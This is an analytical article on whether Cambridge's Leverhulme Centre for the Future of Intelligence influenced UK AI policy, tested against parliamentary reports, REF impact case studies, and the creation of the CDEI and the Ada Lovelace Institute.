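# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and AI policy in the UK and abroad

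## The centre, and how to tell whether advice changed policy

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016. Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, history, literary studies, engineering and other fields. They have given evidence to the UK Parliament, advised the civil servants who set up a national advisory body on data and AI, and worked with the United Nations and the government of Singapore. These activities are easier to establish than any effect they had on what governments did.

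### Money, partners and people

The centre owes its name and most of its money to the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Trust for a centre that would study both the near and the distant future of AI. The philosopher Huw Price, its first academic director, described the grant as ten years of core funding in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a short account for other philosophers of science. Other charities later gave smaller sums, which came to about £2 million by the time Cambridge wrote its *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, a statement on its philosophy research for a 2021 national assessment.

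Three other universities joined at the start: Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The centre's *About the project* page now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as "spokes".

Stephen Cave became executive director in July 2016. He has a doctorate in philosophy and had spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the biography *Stephen Cave* on the university's site. One of the two people running the centre therefore already knew how a government department takes advice. Price retired from the Cambridge chair in 2020 but stayed on for a time to lead CFI. As of 2026, Cave is academic director and Rachel Adams is executive director. Adams also founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the university's notice *Dr Rachel Adams*.

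### The sister centre

CFI grew out of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Price founded in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CSER studies dangers that could end humanity or wreck civilisation, including AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its executive director in 2015, developed the bid for the Leverhulme grant with Price. CSER's announcement of the award, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), described the new body as a "stand-alone centre" that would work closely with CSER. The University of Cambridge's 2021 statement nonetheless counts winning the grant among CSER's achievements. Since November 2023 both centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cave co-directs. Sonja Amadae directs CSER, and the institute's *People* page lists the staff of the two centres together.

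The overlap matters because Cambridge has claimed policy influence for each centre separately, in two documents that it sent to the same philosophy panel. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* covers CFI, and *Existential Risk* covers CSER. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh appear in both. The CFI document lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as project leader at CFI and notes that both centres employ him. The CSER document lists him as director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme that the centres run jointly. Both summaries begin their main claim with the words "Thanks to the Centre's research and lobbying activity".

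The claims overlap too. CFI's document reports influence on OpenAI's charter of April 2018, and CSER's reports influence on the company's decision in early 2019 to hold back some results. Both claim some influence on the House of Lords report on AI. CFI's summary also mentions contributions to American and EU strategies, but its detailed pages don't return to either, while CSER's document describes submissions to the European Commission and a citation in a report from a US government partnership. The overlap need not be dishonest, since an official who telephoned Ó hÉigeartaigh had no reason to care which centre he was working for at the time. But "CFI influenced this policy" often claims more than the evidence supports, and it is safer to credit a named researcher or the two centres together.

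### The public route and the private one

The best-documented way for an academic to contribute to policymaking in Britain is through a select committee, a group of members of one House of Parliament that investigates a subject and makes recommendations. Most Commons committees examine the work of a particular department. Lords committees tend to cover broader themes, and the Lords sometimes appoint a committee for a single inquiry, as they did for AI in 2017.

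A committee starts an inquiry by publishing a call for evidence, with a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone may submit answers, known as written evidence, and the committee puts nearly all of them online. It then invites far fewer people to give oral evidence, usually in public, and publishes a transcript. Members may also visit companies or laboratories, or hold private seminars. The committee's staff draft a report for the chair, and the members amend and agree it. The final report sets out numbered conclusions and recommendations, with footnotes to the evidence behind them. By convention, the government is expected to respond in writing within two months. It can accept or reject a recommendation, but it often does neither and says that existing policy already meets the point.

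A committee's recommendations are not binding, but the procedure produces a set of dated texts. A historian can compare a submission with the report, and the report with the response, to see which ideas survived. Footnotes are the weak point of this method, because a committee cites evidence partly because it was persuaded by it and partly because a respectable source helps support a conclusion the members had already reached, and a reader can't tell from the footnote which reason applied.

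Advice to civil servants does not follow this sequence. An official drafting a policy may ring an academic, invite several to a round table, or circulate a paper for comment. Departments publish lists of outside meetings held by ministers and the most senior officials, but there is usually no public record of a conversation with the middle-ranking official who is writing the document.

That gap matters because such conversations are an important route into policy. For *Government and academia*, a report for the think tank the Institute for Government, McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026) interviewed more than 30 officials, academics and go-betweens. They describe how departments formally seek expertise by publishing lists of research questions, borrowing academics on secondment, appointing advisory groups and commissioning studies. But they also found that networks of experts, including informal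 personal contacts, are among the sources officials value most, particularly when working under pressure. Early conversations help a team to frame its problem and test its assumptions before the formal work begins, so outsiders may have most effect at the stage that is least documented. *Government and academia* describes practice in 2026, but it also reports that departments' main mechanisms have stayed broadly the same since 2018, so its findings probably apply to the years in which CFI was advising on new institutions for AI.

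McAlary and colleagues also cite a 2022 mapping exercise that counted at least 46 university bodies devoted to policy engagement, and more have opened since. The researchers warn that some of these bodies' activity may serve mainly to raise the profile of a researcher or an institution. One cause of the growth is the national assessment for which Cambridge wrote its two documents.

### The impact case study

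That assessment is the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK's four higher-education funding bodies use to judge university research. It first ran in 2014 and again in 2021. Universities submit their work subject by subject, and expert panels grade the quality of the research, the environment that supports it, and its impact, meaning its effect outside academia. The grades help decide how much public research money each university receives. In the next round, due in 2029, engagement and impact will make up a quarter of the assessment.

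Universities write case studies for the impact grade. Each is about five pages long and follows a fixed template, with indicative limits of 100 words for the summary, 500 for the research and 750 for the impact, followed by a list of sources that corroborate the claims. Panels of academics and users of research then grade the case studies. The panels do not call rival claimants or divide credit between them, and several universities can each claim a part in the same policy. The published results are little help in assessing a single claim, because they give the spread of grades for a university's whole submission in a subject and no mark for each case study.

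The high grades alone are also weak evidence, because they were common. In 2021, half of the impact that universities submitted was graded "outstanding" and a further 38% "considerable", according to *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023). The funding bodies commissioned this study from the research institute RAND Europe and two partners. It covered all 6,361 published case studies, mostly using software to sort them by topic and search their text, and researchers read about 267 in full. It mapped what universities said about their impact and did not set out to test whether the claims were true. Governments were among the five most common kinds of beneficiary, and "ethics and artificial intelligence" was the main topic of 69 case studies, so CFI was far from alone in reporting influence in this field. Stevenson and colleagues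 also warn that case studies are a sample that universities select with the REF's rules in mind, so they are not a guide to the whole of universities' impact.

The rules limited what CFI's case covers. Because the case went to the philosophy panel, the University of Cambridge confined it to research that philosophers had led or carried out, which leaves out part of the interdisciplinary centre's work. The case also stops at about the end of 2020.

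It remains the fullest single account of CFI's dealings with government, because it records who consulted whom, at which workshop and about which draft, details that nobody else had a reason to write down. Five of its twelve corroborating sources are testimonials that Cambridge collected from officials and partners, and it quotes from four of them. A civil servant's written statement that an academic helped to shape a policy is evidence that a search of Parliament's website would not turn up. But the university chose whom to ask, and it had money at stake in the answers. The witnesses may have their own interests too. One was the chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that had funded some of CFI's research, who was well placed to know what the money had produced but also had some reason to think it well spent.

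The case study is best read as a list of leads. Readers can use any public document it points to to confirm or correct its claims. If a claim rests only on a testimonial, its reliability depends on how much the witness knew about how the decision was made, and an account of a particular change is better evidence than general praise.

### Four questions

Counting citations is not enough to tell whether advice changed policy. Suppose a committee opens an inquiry into software that decides how soon hospital patients see a doctor. A university centre submits evidence calling for a public register of such software. The committee quotes the centre and recommends a register, the government accepts, and a year later the register exists. The centre can point to all of this as evidence of its influence. But the health department had settled on a register before the inquiry opened, and eleven other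 bodies had asked for one, so the register would have been created without the centre.

Meanwhile, a lecturer at another university had spent twenty minutes on the phone with the official who drafted the plan, and had noticed that it covered only software that hospitals write themselves, not software they buy. The official added a sentence to cover bought software, and the register now includes hundreds of products it would otherwise have missed. No document mentions the lecturer, who could claim credit only if the official agreed to write a letter about it.

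Four questions help to tell the centre's kind of case from the lecturer's.

1. Did an official text take up the advice? A footnote is the weakest form of this. A recommendation that adopts the idea is stronger, and a government document that commits money or staff to it is stronger again. A match in some unusual detail also counts for more than a shared theme, since by 2018 almost everyone who wrote to a committee about AI thought that it needed ethical oversight.

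2. Did the advice come before the decision? Here dates do most of the work. Advice that arrives after a minister has announced a new body cannot have caused the announcement, though it may still have shaped what the body went on to do, and that should count as a separate and smaller claim.

3. Were others asking for the same thing? On the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the advisory body announced in 2017, the University of Cambridge itself concedes that CFI was "one of many organisations lobbying for this new form of governance". A chorus can move a government when a single voice would not, so the answer "yes" does not reduce a contribution to nothing. It does shift the search towards whatever CFI asked for that the others did not.

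4. Did the result last? McAlary and colleagues observe that departments are apt to reshape, absorb or close their advisory bodies as priorities change. Influence on a body that later disappears was still influence, but it was worth less to the public than the same influence on one that survived. A case study from 2021 cannot settle this, and the answer has to come from what governments did afterwards.

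## Evidence to Parliament: the House of Lords AI inquiry and later hearings

Eight months after CFI opened, the House of Lords began an inquiry into many of the subjects the centre studied. On 29 June 2017 the House appointed a 13-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. The committee received 223 written submissions and, between October and December, questioned 57 witnesses at 22 sessions. Its report, *AI in the UK*, appeared on 16 April 2018 with 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations.

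CFI contributed a small share of this evidence. The committee's list of witnesses includes five written submissions from the centre, two of them joint with CSER, and nobody who gave oral evidence on its behalf. On 16 November 2017, six of the committee's 13 members met CFI researchers in Cambridge, where they also visited Microsoft's research laboratory and two AI start-ups. The talks at CFI covered four subjects: the transparency of AI systems, the stories people tell about AI, its misuse, and different kinds of intelligence. Four of the five submissions have consecutive reference numbers (AIC0236 to AIC0239), well after the first (AIC0182), so the researchers may have sent them to follow up the four talks.

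A visit gives academics time with committee members, but the only published record is a short note, which is harder to quote than a hearing transcript. This may partly explain why CFI appears in one footnote to the chapter on designing AI, while Sandra Wachter, a data ethics specialist at the Oxford Internet Institute who gave oral evidence, appears in five.

### Bias in the data and in the algorithm

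That one footnote is in a passage on prejudice in automated decisions. The committee gave the example of software that screens job applications and is trained on the records of past candidates. If past interviewers turned people down because of their age or ethnicity, the software is likely to learn to do the same. In its first submission, CFI warned that correcting the records would not be enough, because an algorithm can make a bias in the data worse, hide it, or create a new one.

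In its conclusions, the committee accepted the point and told developers to look for biases "embedded in the algorithms themselves" as well as in the data. However, other witnesses had said much the same. Research Councils UK, which then represented the main public funders of research, had written that discrimination may emerge only when an algorithm processes particular data, and the committee quoted this just before it quoted CFI. The publisher LexisNexis had also listed errors in the algorithm as a source of bias.

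The committee also explained the problem differently from CFI, which had described a technical difficulty. The committee wrote that developers' choices reflect their own beliefs and prejudices, and that the main remedies were codes of conduct and a wider mix of genders, ethnicities and social classes among developers. CFI's researchers and Wachter had argued for a wider range of academic disciplines, but the committee's conclusions on bias don't mention this.

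The formal recommendation was narrower still. The committee asked the government to use the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a public fund for research with industry, to pay for tools that test training data for bias. It did not ask for tools to test the algorithms, the part of the problem CFI had stressed. The idea of using the fund seems to have come from Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage, who had told the committee that research on bias needed more government money and had named the fund as a possible source.

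In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers acknowledged that data can reflect the inequalities of the society it comes from. They promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and to recruit a more diverse workforce, but they did not mention the fund. CFI's warning helped support a conclusion that several witnesses shared, but it had no visible effect on what the government agreed to do.

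### Transparency and stories about AI

Two of the subjects that CFI presented in Cambridge, transparency and stories, have their own sections in the committee's report. The footnotes in those sections cite other people and not the centre, though the talks may still have influenced the members' thinking.

The committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Where deep neural networks could not yet do this, the committee was prepared to delay their use for particular purposes. The government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter AI development, and the health department objected that many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would depend on deep learning. The department preferred partial explanations, such as counterfactuals,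 which identify a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. The government did not adopt the committee's recommendation, so any influence CFI had on it would have made little difference.

The committee's section on stories begins with the popular image of AI as a humanoid robot. Many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and the press for frightening the public, while other witnesses blamed the researchers for exaggerating what their systems could do. The committee concluded that the government should neither interfere with reporting on AI nor try to promote "an entirely positive view" of it. Ministers answered that they were working towards "a more constructive narrative", which does not fit easily with that advice. The stories people tell about AI were one of CFI's research subjects, but the academics the committee cited on these questions came from elsewhere.

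### Research too risky to publish

During the visit, researchers proposed that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished. This is the clearest case of a distinctive idea from Cambridge. Academics usually publish their methods so that others can check and build on them, but criminals and hostile states can use published methods too. The committee recorded the proposal in paragraph 326 of its report and noted in the next paragraph that other experts preferred guidelines.

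The committee did not endorse limits on publication. It concluded that the Alan Turing Institute and the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) were well placed to advise researchers on how others might misuse their work, which is close to what the other experts wanted. It also made a recommendation of its own, in paragraph 329, that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless applicants showed that they understood how others might misuse it and described how they would prevent this.

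Both ideas respond to the same worry, but a limit on publication would apply once the results are known and the danger is easier to judge, while a condition on a grant would apply before the work begins, when applicants can only guess at what they will find. A grant condition also wouldn't affect researchers who don't need a grant. The committee observed that leadership in AI research had passed from governments and universities to private companies, and its recommendation would not have covered research those companies funded themselves.

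The official reply weakened the measure further. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that had just brought the research councils together, agreed with the recommendation but announced no new requirement for applicants. It said that reviewers of grant applications already considered ethical issues, and that these "existing processes" would take account of concerns about AI. The reply did not mention universities that give out research money, which the recommendation had also covered.

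The proposal came before the decision and was specific enough to trace, but it did not become policy. At most it helped persuade the committee to make a recommendation about misuse, and it was not the only influence. In February 2018, the month before the committee sent its report to be printed, CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and two other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 experts. The committee cited it in the opening pages of its own report, on the danger of automated fraudulent emails.

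It is also unclear which Cambridge centre deserves credit for the proposal. Paragraph 326 attributes it to researchers at CFI, but the committee's note of the visit lists the people who spoke about misuse as members of CSER. The slip is understandable because the centres share so many staff, and both should probably be credited.

### Regulation and "mundane" risks

The committee's position on two larger questions might look like a defeat for Cambridge. It decided that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and left AI to each industry's existing regulator. It also wrote that the real risks and opportunities of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than a world without work or the arrival of superintelligence (machines that far surpass human abilities). CFI's founders had set it up to study both the near and distant future of AI, and its sister centre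 studies catastrophes.

But the disagreement was small. Neither CFI's warning about bias nor the proposal on publication depended on superintelligence, and neither called for a general law on AI. Cave later told another Lords committee that the AI of the day was much closer to "big data" than to the robots of *The Terminator*, which is close to the AI committee's own view. The AI committee did, however, leave aside half of CFI's programme. Early in its report, it said it would normally use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems built for particular tasks, because there had been "little to no progress" towards general intelligence. This definition left little room for evidence about the longer term.

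CFI can't take credit for the recommendation against a general law either, because others had reached the same position first. A Commons committee had decided in 2016 that specific rules would be premature. In April 2017, two months before the Lords appointed their committee, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had argued for regulating AI sector by sector. The government readily accepted the recommendation, since it matched what ministers already intended.

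### The debate and the follow-up

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to the official page for its *AI in the UK* (2018). That was 12 days over the customary two months, but when the Lords debated the report on 19 November, the minister told the House that the reply had appeared "within the appropriate number of weeks".

According to the minister's account in Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the government had commissioned its own review of AI in early 2017. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti led the review and reported in October 2017, and the government's industrial strategy followed in November. The committee's report came five months after ministers had announced the main new institutions for AI, so it could not have caused them, but the government said the committee's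 recommendations would help shape the CDEI's first programme of work.

The House of Lords Liaison Committee published a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020. The UK Government published its reply, *Government response to AI in the UK*, in February 2021. By then, CFI's executive director had given oral evidence to the Lords on a different question.

### Cave on the national list of risks

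In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine how Britain assesses and prepares for major national hazards. Cave gave evidence to it by video on 13 January 2021, and the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), sets out his argument at length.

Both the witnesses and the committee members included people affiliated with Cambridge. The other three witnesses were Simon Beard of CSER, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* and Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce. The 11 members present included Lord Rees, CSER's co-founder, and Lord Browne, who declared that he was a visiting researcher there. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI inquiry, was also a member. These connections make Cave's invitation weaker evidence of the centre's reputation than an invitation from strangers would have been, though they do not undermine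 his testimony.

The hearing concerned the national security risk assessment, a secret document in which officials compare the dangers facing the country, and its shorter public version, the national risk register. Cave complained that the system treated digital technology as two separate dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation. He asked the peers to imagine a committee considering the risks of the steam engine 200 years earlier. If it looked only at the machine, it might make rules to stop boilers exploding and workers catching their hands in the gears, but it would miss the industrialisation of war, the rapid growth of cities and the creation of a new working class. He argued that AI was a general technology of the same kind and would change many other risks on the list.

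Cave traced the fault to the way officials had drawn up the list, which mixed causes with effects. It put floods, which are a bad outcome, alongside cyberattacks, which could cause several bad outcomes but may do little harm. He wanted the government to begin with a few outcomes to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and then ask what might contribute to each. Civil unrest, for example, might result from both disinformation and unemployment caused by automation. A crowd had stormed the US Capitol the week before, and he asked the committee to picture the same anger after driverless lorries had put a few million truck drivers out of work.

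Under the existing system, one department took responsibility for each risk. Cave thought this sensible, because somebody had to be accountable, but it also encouraged departments to work in isolation. If the list consisted of outcomes instead, every department could advise on how its own subject might help achieve them. He did not ask for a new institution, and thought the Cabinet Office, which already oversaw the process, had enough authority to coordinate it. When Lord Mair asked each witness for a single recommendation, Cave repeated this proposal.

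Cave also gave evidence on public understanding of AI. CFI and the BBC had surveyed about 1,000 people, asking how they would describe AI to a friend. About 40% gave a fairly accurate answer, 25% mentioned robots, and 12% gave an emotional response such as "Scary robots". Cave warned that even the accurate answers did not show that people knew how the technology worked or what its limits were. People who trusted AI too much could be manipulated, while those who feared it might refuse something useful, such as a better medical diagnosis. He recommended teaching digital skills well beyond school, including to retired people, and said that companies and public bodies using AI should explain it in terms ordinary people could follow.

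The committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. According to PreventionWeb's summary, its central conclusion was that the government should stop trying to forecast and reduce individual risks and should instead prepare the whole of society for unpredictable emergencies. Cave had also criticised treating risks separately, but he proposed a better list of risks, while the committee's main proposal was general resilience, which depends less on having the right list.

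Beard's evidence is closer to the committee's main conclusion. He told the committee that an earlier national strategy on biological threats had recommended building a general ability to respond, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment and investing in laboratories. But the government had planned mainly for pandemic influenza, he said, and Covid exposed the weakness of that choice. If evidence from Cambridge did influence the committee's main conclusion, it was more likely CSER's. The case for CSER's influence is still modest, because Thornhill also stressed how risks combine and described national resilience exercises in Sweden that the chair said the committee would need to consider in detail.

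### Submissions by former staff

Two other researchers, Whittlestone and Hobson, gave written evidence to the same committee. Their *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* defined extreme risks, argued that they arise from wider political, technological and environmental conditions, and drew attention to the relationship between these risks and global justice. The document is in the University of Cambridge's repository, but that alone does not make it a statement by CFI.

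Jess Whittlestone later left CFI and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks. There she co-wrote evidence for a House of Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises the submission, which advised Parliament to consider regulation that applies across industries and anticipates dangers. This went further than the Lords did in 2018. The advice was CLTR's, though CFI may have helped to train Whittlestone.

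## The creation of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The University of Cambridge's most ambitious claim for CFI, that it influenced the CDEI's remit, rests mainly on private advice to civil servants. In the detailed pages of its REF case study, the university describes CFI as one lobbyist among many and as "partly responsible" for the inclusion of AI in the remit. In the first-page summary, it makes the stronger claim that CFI's research led to the inclusion. It uses the stronger wording on a public web page about the same work and leaves out the other lobbyists.

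Cambridge cites two parliamentary reports and a testimonial from a senior civil servant to support the claim. The testimonial is much better evidence than the reports.

### The two parliamentary citations

In March 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, recommended a "standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence" at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would set principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation AI needed.

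According to Cambridge, the committee agreed in paragraph 65 with a suggestion from Huw Price, but that paragraph does not mention him. It describes joint evidence from four organisations: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. They had proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. A footnote adds that the campaign group Future Advocacy had made the same point. The committee cites Price in its introduction, in a footnote on general AI, but not in its chapter on ethics and law.

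Others made the comparison with Warnock too. Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told MPs that the Warnock inquiry and the fertility regulator that followed it were "a good model" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

Price had nonetheless proposed a body of his own. He wrote in April 2016 "in a personal capacity", though he introduced himself as the director of the new CFI. He confined himself to the long term, arguing in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could say when machines would match human intelligence, so a single decisive intervention was impractical and the government would have to keep watching. He wanted a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, with an explicit focus on long-term issues so that short-term concerns would not push them aside.

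The committee may have taken from Price's plan the idea of a permanent commission, unlike Warnock's inquiry, which ended once it had reported. However, two months before Price wrote, the innovation charity Nesta had suggested a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had lasted about 40 years. The committee did not adopt the two features that set Price's plan apart, the long-term focus and the place under the chief scientist.

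It is hard to credit CFI as an institution, because the committee agreed its report on 13 September 2016, before the centre opened. Price had coordinated his evidence with Simon Beard of CSER, CFI's sister centre, and CSER had signed the joint submission, so Cambridge's contribution at this stage came more from CSER. Oxford could claim at least as much credit. The Oxford Martin School (2016), then home to the Future of Humanity Institute, publicised its own researchers' evidence within a week of the report.

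The government did not create the commission. It replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to establish the best principles and regulation, which was much vaguer than a promise to create a new body.

Cambridge's other parliamentary reference is to pages 173–4 of the Lords AI inquiry's report, which it cites for its claim that CFI argued for a new governance body in written evidence. Those pages contain the committee's note of its visit to Cambridge, not written evidence, and none of the four talks listed there was about a new public body. The citation therefore does not prove the claim, and the case study does not identify which of CFI's five submissions made the argument.

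Most of the submissions, however persuasive, probably came too late to affect the decision to create the CDEI. The government announced the new body in the Budget of 22 November 2017, six days after the visit. The numbering of the five submissions suggests that four of them followed up the talks, in which case they reached the Lords around the time of the announcement or later. The Lords committee reported in April 2018 and treated the creation of the CDEI as already decided.

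### When AI entered the remit

By November 2017 the idea of an official body for data or AI had been circulating for nearly two years. The two most important proposals came that summer. In their manifesto for the June 2017 election, the Conservatives promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission. The same month, in *Data Management and Use*, the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, called for a body to oversee the whole system of data governance, including its application to machine learning.

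| Date | Who proposed it | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Nesta | Machine intelligence | Commission with powers like those of the old pollution commission |
| April 2016 | Price | Long-term future of AI | Standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
| October 2016 | Commons committee | AI | Standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute |
| May 2017 | Conservative Party | Use of data | Expert commission to advise regulators and Parliament |
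| June 2017 | Royal Society and British Academy | Data use, including machine learning | Independent body to steward existing institutions |
| November 2017 | Government (the CDEI) | Data and AI | Advisory body inside a department |

Cambridge's best argument that it influenced the CDEI rests on how the plans changed after the Conservative manifesto. The commission promised in the manifesto was the CDEI's closest predecessor, but the pledge concerned data. Six months later, with the Conservatives still in office, the new body covered AI as well. The university says that the team developing the remit consulted CFI's researchers several times, but it does not give dates. If those conversations took place between May and November, they coincided with the change in remit.

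But there were other reasons to put data and AI together. The Commons committee had wanted its AI commission to work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the government had already agreed to set up at the Turing Institute. In October 2016 the Royal Society (2016) said that its joint review with the British Academy would cover data science and machine learning, and hoped that the results would help the government with "technologies such as AI" and data use more generally. The academies' working group also included the trade association techUK, as it recalled in *Why Data Governance Thinking Must Keep Pace to Secure UK's AI Future*, although it had warned MPs the year before that over-regulation could stifle innovation.

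The Hall–Pesenti review mainly proposed ways to grow the AI industry, including an AI Council to bring companies, academics and government together. The Royal Society had also contributed to this work, and its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) welcomed the inclusion of several of the Society's own recommendations. Ministers who had just received that review would have struggled to explain a data ethics body that ignored AI, so AI would probably have entered the remit even without CFI.

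### What the civil servant credited to Cave

The testimonial comes from Cora Govett, the deputy director for digital regulation and markets at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which created the CDEI. Govett's team did the early work to establish that the government needed a new body. Govett credits CFI, "and Stephen Cave especially", with critical help in that phase. Cave helped to identify the ethical challenges of AI, and he and his colleagues took part in round tables and contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting". Govett says Cave "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work".

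Govett's testimonial is strong praise, and some of it is specific. It is about whether the body was needed, how it should be designed and what it should study first. But the published extract does not include the claim Cambridge uses it to support. Govett does not say there that AI was missing from the remit until CFI argued for it, or that Cave changed the remit at all.

The discussion paper is the most useful lead, because a reader can compare it with what the CDEI did later. The CDEI published one of its first two major reviews, on online targeting, in February 2020. Online targeting means using data about people to decide which posts, advertisements or products each of them sees. The other review, on bias in algorithmic decisions, followed that November. Govett's account is consistent with this record, and CFI's help with the paper may well have affected the questions the CDEI asked in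 its review of targeting.

It is harder to judge how much Cave influenced the CDEI's creation and early work. Ministers did not need an academic to alert them to targeting by the spring of 2018, because newspapers had just revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used millions of Facebook users' data for political campaigning. Govett does not say which questions came from Cave and which the department already had. A fair reading is that Cave helped officials argue for the CDEI and choose its early work. This claim is more modest than Cambridge's, but it is supported by Govett, who was well placed to know.

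### The Ada Lovelace Institute

CFI also advised on the Ada Lovelace Institute, a new body outside government that studies the social and ethical effects of data, algorithms and AI. The Nuffield Foundation set up the institute in 2018 with £5 million over five years, after about six months of consultation with research organisations and funders.

Tim Gardam, chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, said in a testimonial that CFI's director had helped shape the foundation's initial approach to the institute's remit at a Royal Society seminar. Nuffield then paid CFI for a research project meant to inform the institute's thinking in its first months. Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Cave published the result in 2019 as *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for Research*.

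By then companies, governments and professional bodies had produced many lists of principles for AI, most of which called for values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The CFI researchers thought these lists were a reasonable start but concealed a lot of disagreement, because people used the same word in different senses. A "fair" algorithm might be one that makes as many mistakes about one ethnic group as about another, or one that treats similar individuals alike. There was also too little evidence about what the technology could do, how it affected people and what different parts of the public wanted from it.

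Their most distinctive argument concerned conflicts between principles. Almost everyone can endorse both privacy and better public services, but a health service may need patients' records to improve its treatments, and a list that endorses both values does not help it decide how much of one to give up for the other. The roadmap identified four such tensions for study:

- more accurate decisions and predictions against fair and equal treatment
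- personalised services against solidarity and citizenship
- better and more efficient services against privacy and control over one's own information
- the convenience of automation against people's dignity and self-development

The researchers distinguished three kinds of conflict. In a true dilemma, any choice sacrifices something of value. Other conflicts exist only because of the limits of current technology or resources, and some disappear once people notice an option they had overlooked. Suppose that a hospital's most accurate diagnostic software cannot explain its results. If accuracy and explanation are incompatible in principle, the hospital has to decide which matters more. If only today's methods make them incompatible, it may do better to pay for research, and if a simpler program is just as accurate, it has nothing to trade off. Because each kind of conflict calls for a different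 response, the researchers wanted people to study the tensions before writing more principles. Study can't settle a true dilemma, so the roadmap proposed public deliberation for those cases, which leaves the hard question of whose view should prevail.

Gardam said that CFI's conclusions "are now reflected in the Institute's mission statement and strategy". The roadmap could have shaped both, but not the decision to found the institute, which Nuffield had already done before CFI published it. Cambridge also cites the institute's strategy for 2019–20, which includes a partnership with CFI on comparative research across countries. The partnership is stronger evidence of collaboration than of influence. Even so, Gardam's account of a seminar, a commission and a strategy is more complete than anything Cambridge offers for the CDEI's remit, and it is clear what CFI argued.

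### What became of the CDEI

In 2020 the House of Lords Liaison Committee questioned Roger Taylor, chair of the CDEI, and Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, at the same session. Both bodies were new, but the Ada Lovelace Institute had its own research endowment and did not answer to ministers, while the CDEI was part of a government department. In 2018 ministers had said they intended to make the CDEI independent by statute, which would have made it harder for a later government to redirect or abolish it, but Parliament never passed the law.

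Besides its two early reviews, the CDEI ran a regular survey of public attitudes to data and AI. It also helped to develop a standard for algorithmic transparency, under which public bodies publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use and what they use them for. The CDEI later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which announced the survey's third wave on its blog and described the standard as among the first initiatives of its kind in the world. Ministers gave the standard more force than the CDEI ever had when they made it a requirement for central government departments in 2024.

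The CDEI meanwhile became less independent. DCMS had appointed a refreshed board of outside advisers to guide its next phase, but the government disbanded the board in September 2023. By then the CDEI had moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The new name, which omits the word "ethics", was meant to "more accurately reflect its mission". The government's notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, describes it as a directorate that supports the department's aims of innovation and economic growth.

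Under its new name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit mostly helped other organisations to use AI well. It published a Model for Responsible Innovation, which it presented as a practical framework for dealing with the ethical risks of AI projects. In March 2024 it published a Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and research that the law firm Slaughter and May described for its clients in *This is not a drill*.

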